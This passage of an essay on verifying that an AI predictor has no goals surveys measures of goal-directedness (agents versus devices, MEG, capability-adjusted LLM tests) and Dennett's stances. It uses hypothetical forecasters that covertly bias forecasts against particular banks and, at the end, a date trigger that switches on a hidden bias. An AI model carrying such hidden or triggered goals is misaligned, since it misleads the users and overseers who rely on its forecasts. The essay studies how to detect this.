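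The reverse doesn't hold, because training code can satisfy the requirement in words and fail the mathematical one even when no preference is involved. Suppose that, through an oversight, training asks about Ashby twice as often as about Barton. The best answer to both questions is still 0.5, and nothing rewards the network for where the branch goes. But a given error about Ashby now counts twice as much as the same error about Barton, so the objective isn't invariant.

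To remedy this kind of imbalance, Bengio and colleagues suggest using an average of losses on individual questions as the objective and including equivalent questions equally often in training. They expect the formal requirement to hold automatically under these conditions. Their argument is more convincing for the objective than for the training process. A network already trained on far more text about Ashby will probably learn about the two towns at different speeds, even if questions about them appear equally often. Its updates would then be asymmetrical because of how its weights store what it has already learned.

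They leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work and accept that the formal requirement may need to be relaxed. A relaxed version would need a limit on how unequally a Predictor, or its training, may treat equivalent outcomes. For the walk, even a small allowance could matter. A constant bias of 0.01 to the right moves it by an average of 0.02 per step, or 200 over 10,000 steps, which is twice an unbiased walk's typical distance from its starting point.

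## Measuring whether goals help to predict a network's behaviour

A developer who makes the stance claim is saying that nobody would predict her network's outputs better by assuming that it wants something. This is easier to test than consequence-invariance because it concerns only how well people can predict the network. She needs one description of the network that names a goal, another that doesn't, and a way to compare their predictions, usually log probability. If the first description gave a probability of 0.8 to what the network did and the second gave 0.5, the first scored higher by ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47 nats.

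The result depends heavily on which goal-free description is used for comparison. The developer can predict her bank forecaster's every output perfectly by running the network, so assuming it has a goal can't improve her predictions. The same is true of a chess engine she can run. The stance claim therefore means little unless the goal-free description is simpler than the network itself.

### Agents and devices

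In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare goal-based descriptions of a system with mechanical ones. A "device" description maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs, while an "agent" description specifies a goal and derives the outputs that would serve it. They take some informal examples from Dennett. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path better. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

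To make this exact, Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of many device descriptions, weighted by their prior probabilities, and do the same for many agent descriptions. Write M_d and M_g for the probabilities that the two averages give to the observed outputs. If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The test used an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chose its next move based on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Each agent took a shortest route to one of the balloons, but made some proportion of mistakes. The table gives the negative log probability of each path under the two averages, in nats, so the lower figure marks the better description.

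| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to a balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The agent description is also favoured for the object that took almost twice as many steps as necessary, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led the object there at all.

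The 92% probability that the random path came from a device is misleading, because giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, and beaten both descriptions. The formula only compares devices with agents, so it can favour one of them even when neither predicts well.

The answer also depends on which agents the observer considers. One object set off towards a balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than devices did, at 92.14 nats against 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agents' figure fell to 30.30.

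Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general version that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. A device program can then include an agent's goal and the code for pursuing it, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. If the weights also penalise computing time, the penalty applies to this planning in devices but not in agents, and almost anything may look like an agent. They propose correcting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. That is reasonable, but a developer who reports a 10% probability that a network is an agent would also have to report the penalty, because the probability depends on it.

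### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random choice as the baseline. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much predictions of a system's behaviour improve on that baseline when we assume that the system optimises a given utility function.

A perfect optimiser is easy to predict, but most systems pursue goals imperfectly, and a goal alone doesn't determine what mistakes they will make. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a system could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible beyond that level of success. MEG uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system:

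MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(d | x) − ln(1/k) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is a decision, x is the information available for that decision, and k is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, E_π averages over what the system does, and the maximum is over the most random policies π* for the utility U.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes to it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policies then have the form

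P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The best match for this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its score is therefore

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193 nats.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats) |
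|---|---|
| Always | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.193 |
| Never | 0.693 |

A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as highly as one that always takes it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. They also offer a signed version, in which any system that does worse than chance gets a negative score and the avoiding mouse would score −0.693, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. A developer should probably report the sign, because without it a forecaster that causes bank runs could have the same score as one that prevents them.

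The score can be read as evidence for the cheese-seeking policy over random choice. Each trial with the 80% mouse adds 0.193 nats on average, so 20 trials give about 3.9 nats, or odds of 47 to 1.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because neither affects what the system prefers. They also prove that the unsigned score is never negative and that the score can't exceed the sum of ln k over all the decisions. The maximum is therefore 13.86 nats for ten moves with four options each, compared with 0.693 for the mouse's single choice, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

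They also prove that the score is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. A bank forecaster tested on old records can't affect which banks failed, so its score for a utility over bank failures is zero, whatever it forecasts.

### Searching for an unknown goal

The developer may not know which utility to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is changing its users' preferences but doesn't know in what direction. They extend MEG by taking the highest score over a class of utilities, which may contain every utility over some chosen "target" variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent, so there are effectively three utilities to try. For a system that takes instructions, the targets should include the instruction, because the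 outcome the system pursues will vary with it.

One theorem makes it easier to test for goals that lie far in the future. Suppose the system's decisions provide no further information about the target once certain intermediate variables are known. Then the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. If a forecast affects a bank's survival only by causing withdrawals, the developer can look for goals about withdrawals without waiting to see whether the bank fails. But she must include the bank's accounts among the intermediate variables, because weak accounts influence both the forecast and the bank's survival.

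For a known utility, an algorithm finds β by gradient ascent. At each step, it compares the average utility the system achieves with the average utility of the policy for the current β. The 80% mouse achieves an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0 the predicted average is 0, so the algorithm raises β until the prediction is also 0.6, which happens at β = ln 2. When the system makes several decisions in a row, each prediction must also account for later decisions, but the algorithm adjusts β by the same comparison.

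When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it along with β. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent it. The search can get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. A high score would therefore count against the claim that a network has no goals, but a low score might only mean that the search missed the right utility function.

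The algorithms also need to try out different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. For the bank forecaster, this would mean publishing forecasts that nobody believes and seeing which banks collapse. In practice, the developer would need a simulation, and her score would be only as good as the simulation's model of depositors.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in one corner. The reward was 10 for being in the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other. On each move, there was a 30% chance that wind would push the agent an extra square towards the cliff. They first studied policies that made some of their moves at random. On the measure, a policy with 10% random moves scored 2.4 for the official reward, one with 50% scored 0.20, and one with 80% scored almost nothing.

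The policy with 10% random moves scored 26.1 when the utility was found by search instead of set to the official reward. Some other utility therefore predicted the policy's behaviour far better than the official reward did, even though the policy was nearly optimal for that reward. A developer who tested only the goal she had in mind could seriously underestimate how goal-directed her network is.

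Their other experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal to make the task easier.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the official reward | MEG from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, so the score for the official reward fell, apart from a small rise at the end. The search kept finding high scores because the policies always went to the nearest part of the goal, as if only those squares counted. In the first row, the search scored below the official reward's 37.8. It seems to have got stuck, because a search over utilities that included the official reward should have found at least that score.

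### A utility for every behaviour

If the search can use any utility, it will always succeed. A network that always gives the same answer to the same question is optimal for the utility that rewards exactly those answers, and it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. Their solution is to leave the system's own actions out of the target variables, and they mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative.

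Xu and Rivera also restrict the utilities, but by focusing on sparse rewards. Besides their experiments on language models, they generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for a randomly chosen reward and picked policies at random for the rest. A classifier could partly distinguish the two groups of policies, mainly by how often a policy stayed in the same state. The policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and reached more states. This suggests the restriction captures something real about pursuing rewards in such problems, but the restriction excludes any goal that depends on many states.

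Forecasters pose a more specific problem, because accuracy is itself a utility. Suppose the bank forecaster must choose one of the 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99, the right answer is always among them, and nobody publishes its choice. A network that always gives the right answer is the only one that maximises the logarithmic score. Its MEG is therefore ln 99, or 4.6 nats per forecast. This is the highest possible value, so by this measure a perfect Predictor would be as goal-directed as any system could be.

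This defeats the stance claim unless the developer says which utilities it covers. The obvious choice is to allow accuracy and list the excluded utilities over events outside the forecast, such as withdrawals, the bank's survival or the newspaper's sales. She would then be claiming that none of the listed utilities helps to predict the forecasts, and a reviewer would know which ones to test. If the list omits the share price of a rival bank, it gives no assurance about that price. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score can be misleadingly low if nobody thought to measure the right variable.

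Even with such a list, random choice is a poor baseline for judging a forecaster. Honest forecasts tend to frighten the depositors of weak banks and reassure those of strong ones, so a utility that favours weak banks failing and strong ones surviving might predict an honest forecaster's behaviour much better than random choice would. The developer needs to check whether the excluded utility predicts any behaviour that a goal of accuracy doesn't already predict.

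One way to do this is to look at cases where several forecasts would be correct. In the earlier bank example, both the calm forecast of 0.05 and the alarming one of 0.99 would be correct once published. Suppose a forecasting program always publishes 0.05. If these are its only two options, it scores 0.693 for the utility "the bank survives", the maximum for a choice between two. But the program might follow a rule that doesn't involve survival, such as publishing whichever correct forecast is closest to even odds.

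The developer can distinguish these possibilities by changing how a published forecast affects the outcome. With stronger deposit insurance, the two consistent forecasts become 0.05 and 0.6, and the program that picks the forecast closer to even odds switches to 0.6. If half the test cases have the stronger insurance, its score for survival falls to about 0.03 nats. A program that chooses forecasts to protect the bank continues to publish 0.05 and scores 0.693.

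MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar extension of MEG to changed environments as well as the original one, but have not developed it. An earlier test by Kenton and colleagues already relies on such changes, but it gives only a yes or no answer, whereas MEG measures how goal-directed a system is. Combining the two would suit the developer better than using either alone.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, concludes that a high score establishes only that some utility approximates the behaviour well, not that this utility is the agent's own. So the developer could find that "keep the bank alive" predicts her forecasts and still have to work out why.

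### The missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several technical objections to MEG by altering the example of the mouse. First they remove the cheese. All strategies are then equally good at finding it, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that is searching as hard as it can. Then they replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random behaviour and its best possible behaviour are again the same.

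Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that MEG may already deal with these cases, because it is zero for any utility that the system can't affect. They object that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards it. This would matter if the developer divided each score by its maximum, since she would get 0/0. Without that division it seems harmless, because the wandering mouse and the stone both correctly score zero.

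In their next example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse still makes a choice, and they argue that whether it affects the utility depends on how someone models the situation. But if the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the definition gives a score of zero, because every policy has the same average utility and the most random of them is to choose at random. The score could be above zero if the model also recorded which direction the mouse took and allowed utilities that depend on the direction. The developer already has to make this choice of variables because of the triviality problem.

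In these cases, zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. For example, if a bank is certain to fail whatever the newspaper prints, a forecaster's behaviour can't show whether it has the goal of ruining the bank.

The fourth example is harder because two mice, A and B, look for the same cheese and each takes account of the other's move. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG doesn't allow. Letting A move first removes the loop, but if A walks away from the cheese, B still has to judge whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and they require assumptions about whether the mice are competing.

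A partial reply is to fix mouse B's policy and treat B as part of A's environment. MEG is then well defined for A, but only relative to that policy. The same would apply to two newspapers whose forecasters read each other's forecasts. The developer could measure MEG for her forecaster while holding the rival forecaster fixed, but the result might no longer hold once the rival changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend observing agents together in realistic simulations instead. Even if they are right about the scores, their conclusion weakens the stance claim less than the structural claim, because the stance claim is about how well a description fits.

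### Willingness and ability

A mouse that finds the cheese only 60% of the time may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG can sometimes separate these explanations. In a model where the mouse knows where the cheese is, it scores 0.02 nats. In a model where the mouse has only its sense of smell to go on, and the smell points the right way 60% of the time, a mouse that always follows it scores 0.693 nats, because following the smell is the best available policy. This correction works for missing information but not for poor reasoning, since MEG compares the system with policies that can make the best use of whatever it knows.

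Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability altogether. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

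Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on tasks with three to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, they separately asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower it would have built if it had measured every block as carefully as it measured the single one.

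For example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulation gives 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and generated text saying it should probably take more measurements, but then continued without taking any. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

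Everitt and colleagues checked whether longer conversations were making the models worse. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when given the whole task at once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't bring it close to using its full abilities. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

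These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model put equally little effort into both, the method would underestimate its ability and give it a high score for goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might handle the stone and the black hole, since it compares a system only with what it is capable of. But for each of them the best result is the same as the random result, so the formula divides zero by zero. MEG gives a more useful answer in these cases.

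The most important limitation for the stance claim is that Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement. A low score could therefore result from pursuing a different goal, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that a network has no goals.

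Arghal and colleagues continued this work in 2026, running purely behavioural tests as well as probing the activations of their model in grids. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The drop could suggest that it cared less about distant goals, but a loss of ability explains it at least as well. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

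They also tested for a goal that nobody had given the model. In one set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without the key. If each run counts as a single choice between the paths, and the model would otherwise have used both equally, its MEG for collecting keys is about 0.06 nats. That is less than a tenth of the maximum, but over a hundred runs it adds up to about 6 nats, or odds of roughly 450 to 1 against random choice.

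## Whether having a goal depends on the level of description

Tests of the stance claim compare a description that names a goal with one that doesn't, so the result depends on which descriptions the tester allows. If a developer finds that attributing goals to her bank forecaster doesn't help predict its behavior, the result may reflect her choice of descriptions more than the network. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this dependence is unavoidable, because a thing has goals only relative to a way of describing it. If they are right, she needs to know whether her claim can still be true or false.

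### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the system will work as its designers intended. This is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

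An observer can take the intentional stance towards almost anything by choosing its desires after seeing what it does. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He rejects this description because it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict without it.

But whether something has goals does not seem to depend on what an observer already knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics, and so would have no more need to attribute goals to people than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors and still miss a real pattern. They would miss it if they did not see that quite different movements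 would have had the same effect on the market. He concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

### Patterns that compress the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this more precise with pictures of 900 black or white dots. A message that lists every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a shorter message can describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. By his test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

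The bars can be quite noisy. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. If 25% are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which still leaves 170 bits for describing the bars. At 50%, the exceptions alone take 900 bits and there is no pattern left.

A pattern can pass this test even if a finer description leaves it out. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one simple rule. Some groups of cells move across the grid like objects, and in principle a large enough arrangement of them could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone could predict every cell perfectly from the rule alone, without knowing anything about chess, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. A person who knows that the arrangement plays chess can guess its next move in her head.

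A complete physical description never needs to mention goals, even when it describes a person. So the developer can't show that her network has no goals by pointing out that it only does arithmetic. Her claim rules something out only if it means that no efficient coarser description of the network includes a goal.

Judging efficiency is harder than it looks in the example of the dots. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines the traditional justification for real patterns. It is also unclear what the description has to reproduce. "It will take the rook" is short partly because it gives the chess move and leaves out the cells. Dennett allows such losses when the missing detail doesn't matter to the person using the description. The developer would then have to say which details of the forecasts she is willing to lose, which could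 easily include a bias of one percentage point.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a Predictor

| System | Physical description | Design description | Description with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit | It turns the heater on below 20 °C | It wants the room at 20 °C |
| Chess engine | Voltages change in a chip | It runs this program with these weights | It wants to checkmate its opponent |
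| Predictor | Voltages change in a chip | It returns the probability of an answer given the data | It wants to be accurate |

Describing a thermostat by its goal is no shorter than describing its design. It is also unclear what the goal is about, because, as Dennett points out, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices. If engineers gave the thermostat a camera to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would become harder to use for anything except heating. Saying "it wants the room warm" would then explain more of what it did. Dennett thinks there is no single point in this process at which real beliefs about the world suddenly appear.

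Attributing a goal to the chess engine greatly shortens the description of its moves. Dennett estimates in *Real Patterns* that someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves. If there are 40 legal moves and the remaining four are equally likely, this saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per move. If stating the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate takes 5,000 bits, the savings exceed that length after about 1,500 moves. The engine's own program predicts every move exactly, but it is a far longer description because it includes millions of weights.

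Saying that a good Predictor "wants to be accurate" adds no predictive power, just as attributing a goal to the lectern adds none. The phrase predicts most of the Predictor's answers in a few words, but a description of its design is about as short and predicts the same answers. The Predictor also fits the intentional stance awkwardly because Dennett's rule in *True Believers* is to credit a system with believing the truths relevant to its interests, and LawZero's Predictor isn't supposed to have interests. An observer could credit it with an interest in whatever question it receives, but this wouldn't help her predict anything she couldn't already predict from the question.

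A goal of helping a particular lender would help explain the forecaster's estimates. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a test for such cases, which it calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different things it senses. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but describing them all as food-seeking unites them. Suppose the forecaster overestimates the chance that the lender's rivals will fail and underestimates the chance that the lender will be fined. If the lender's interest explains both errors, and nothing in the accounts or the wording does, then the goal meets the condition.

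### Disagreements about whether goals are real

On Fodor's view, beliefs and desires require explicit representation. The developer's claim is then either true or false, because a network either explicitly represents an objective or doesn't, however anyone describes it.

The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to describe behaviour so much better that people will stop explaining it in terms of beliefs and desires. If the same happened for artificial networks, "it has no goals" would be true of every network, including the dangerous ones, and would no longer be reassuring. Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading, thinks that the pattern of beliefs and desires exists only in the minds of observers. Dennett replies that predictions from beliefs and desires have an impressive record, whereas nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

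Dennett's own view is in between. An uncomfortable consequence is that two patterns can be equally real, with no deeper fact about which of them gives a person's real beliefs. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her well, and each treats his own failures as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, Brown's interpretation isn't necessarily better, because Jones may have been right in other cases where Brown was wrong.

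The same could happen with a network. Suppose two descriptions of the bank forecaster each mispredict 200 of its 10,000 forecasts. One describes it as accurate apart from some noise, and the other as favouring a certain lender, again with some noise. Only the second predicts a false alarm about the lender's largest rival during a financial crisis. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about which description gives the network's real goal. But there is still a fact about what the network would output in that crisis, and the developer can find it by running the network on that case.

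### This cheese, any cheese, or no hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main arguments is that the same behavior can fit goals specified more or less narrowly. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or no longer being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or only to claim it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each condition added to the description of a goal makes it a different goal. They see no general way to tell which one a system has without precise definitions, which would be highly impractical.

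Experiments can settle some of these questions. A mouse that wanted only the original piece of cheese should lose interest if someone swaps it for another, and one that was only hungry should stay where it is if it has just been fed. But we can always find another distinction to test. Twenty more yes-or-no conditions give about a million versions of the goal, and many of them will fit everything the mouse has done so far.

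This is a bigger problem for someone who attributes a goal than for someone who denies one. An observer has to choose among the million versions to say exactly what the mouse wants. She doesn't have to tell them apart to deny that it has any goal involving cheese, but she does have to show that none of them helps predict what the mouse does.

However, a network can have a narrow goal even when it appears to have no broad one. If the forecaster adds five percentage points to its forecast for one bank in a thousand, its forecasts are too high by only 0.005 points on average. Assuming that it aims to cause alarm about banks in general would predict almost nothing, but assuming that it aims to cause alarm about that particular bank would predict the bias well. The developer's denial therefore has to cover narrow goals as well as broad ones, and there are a great many narrow ones.

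### Goals paired with beliefs

An observer who attributes a goal also has to attribute beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system as doing its best to bring about some event in an environment that it may be wrong about. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that systems generally have many. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), applies the same approach to observable behaviour without referring to the system's internal state.

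Suppose the forecaster gives a sound bank a high chance of failure. The forecaster might want to be accurate and wrongly believe that the bank's accounts are weak, or it might know that they are strong and want to start a run. Levine notes that, even in principle, we cannot recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions. The developer could therefore defend her claim against almost any evidence by attributing each bias to a mistaken belief.

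Dennett partly answers this by arguing that people can keep a poor interpretation only by telling increasingly contrived stories. If the forecaster believes that the accounts are weak, it should also expect the bank to do badly in its next audit. If it doesn't, the developer has to attribute another strange belief to it to explain why, and each added belief makes her description longer.

### Agency and reference frames

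In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that agency as a whole is relative to a reference frame. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Checking any of these conditions requires a prior choice, and a reference frame is a set of such choices.

The boundary of an agent that uses a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or just the last few layers. Whether the agent is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own test. The observer also needs some principle for excluding trivial goals, such as a lectern's goal of staying where it is. A network with frozen weights adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting,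 but not if its rule for producing output has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define reference frames mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be the criterion, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It divides information processing into three ordered classes and restricts genuine agency to systems capable of the highest. With a necessary condition, the developer could rule out agency in any network that failed it. But she would still have to decide whether to apply the condition to the network alone or to the network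 with its Scaffold.

### Relative claims that are still true or false

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a claim that depends on the frame can still be true or false once someone has chosen one. For example, it is a fact that a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track.

The developer can make her claim definite in the same way. She has to specify which variables the goals may concern, which class of goals she is denying, and what resources the observer has. Let R stand for those resources, meaning the maximum length of a description and the computing time available for using it. Her claim is then that, for every goal U in the class,

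L_R(no goal) − L_R(U) ≤ ε.

L_R(no goal) is the average loss of the best predictions the observer can make without using a goal, L_R(U) is the average loss of the best predictions using U, and ε is the largest improvement she is willing to ignore. This seems compatible with the view of Rajcic and Søgaard, who accept that such measures can be useful if people make their assumptions prominent and apply them in appropriate settings.

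She could still make her claim true but useless by leaving out the variables that matter. Which variables she should include therefore depends largely on the harm that the safety argument is meant to rule out.

Reviewers may also describe the same events with different variables. Levine discusses Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions that guarantee that if two models make the same predictions, their hidden variables can be translated into each other. When those conditions hold, the developer's choice of which reviewer's variables to use should matter less.

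### When the network is more capable than the observer

The observer's resources are harder to fix. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that whether data look random or structured depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a secret seed into a long series of digits. Without the seed, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. By Dennett's test the output contains a real pattern, because a short description of it exists, but that observer cannot detect the pattern.

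Patterns in the Game of Life become less useful for prediction as an observer gains computing power. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the cells, while a limited one has to learn how the larger objects behave. For the same reason, attributing goals to a network doesn't help a developer who predicts its behavior by running it.

A weak observer has the opposite problem, because he may know the right goal but be unable to predict individual actions from it. A beginner who knows that a grandmaster wants to win still can't tell which of 40 legal moves she will choose, but he can predict the result. If he gives her a 0.99 chance of beating him instead of 0.5, his log score improves by 0.68 nats when she wins. A developer whose network is more capable than she is should therefore test whether a goal helps her predict outcomes as well as individual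 actions.

Outcomes can provide evidence slowly, though. Suppose the network's forecasts raise the failure rate among a lender's rivals from 5% to 6%. Each rival then provides about 0.001 nats of evidence on average, so the developer would need about 3,000 rivals to reach odds of 20 to 1. Few lenders have that many, and the network would already have caused some of them to fail.

She can improve the test by setting separate limits on a description's length and on the time spent computing its predictions. "It chooses the forecast that most helps this lender" is short, but working out what it predicts might take as much computation as the network uses. A tight time limit would exclude this description even if it were correct. If she limits only the length, an observer has time to work out what a goal would predict, but can't avoid mentioning goals by copying out the network's billions of weights.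 The observer could be another AI system, if it is capable enough and she has reason to trust it.

Repeating the test with increasingly capable observers would also help. Suppose that attributing a goal to the network doesn't improve a small model's predictions, but improves a larger model's by 0.01 nats and the best available model's by 0.04. Then the small model's result was misleading, and a still better observer might show a larger improvement. If the improvement is zero for every observer, her claim is more credible, but only for observers up to that level. If the network is more capable than all of them, she would do better to rely on what she can establish about its training, because she can check which data and scores the training used without predicting the network's behavior.

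## Goals that appear only under some conditions

Even if a developer knows exactly which data and scores shaped her bank forecaster, she has seen it answer only a few of the questions it could receive. Suppose its forecasts are unbiased until a question includes a date after 2027, and favour one lender from then on. Until 2028, her tests would probably support her claim that the forecaster has no goals, whether she made a structural, causal or stance claim.

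A goal is manifest if it shows in a system's behaviour under the conditions someone has observed, and latent if it would show only under other conditions. So the same bias can be latent for a tester who uses old questions and manifest for one who changes the dates.

The date in this example is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a behaviour on. A goal can also be latent because it belongs to a character that nobody has yet prompted the model to play. Even if a language model favours no outcome as a predictor of text, it may write as someone who wants the bank to fail when it continues a speculator's letter. Other goals appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. A newspaper might fine-tune the forecaster on a few hundred of its own reports and find that the forecaster has become alarmist about every bank.

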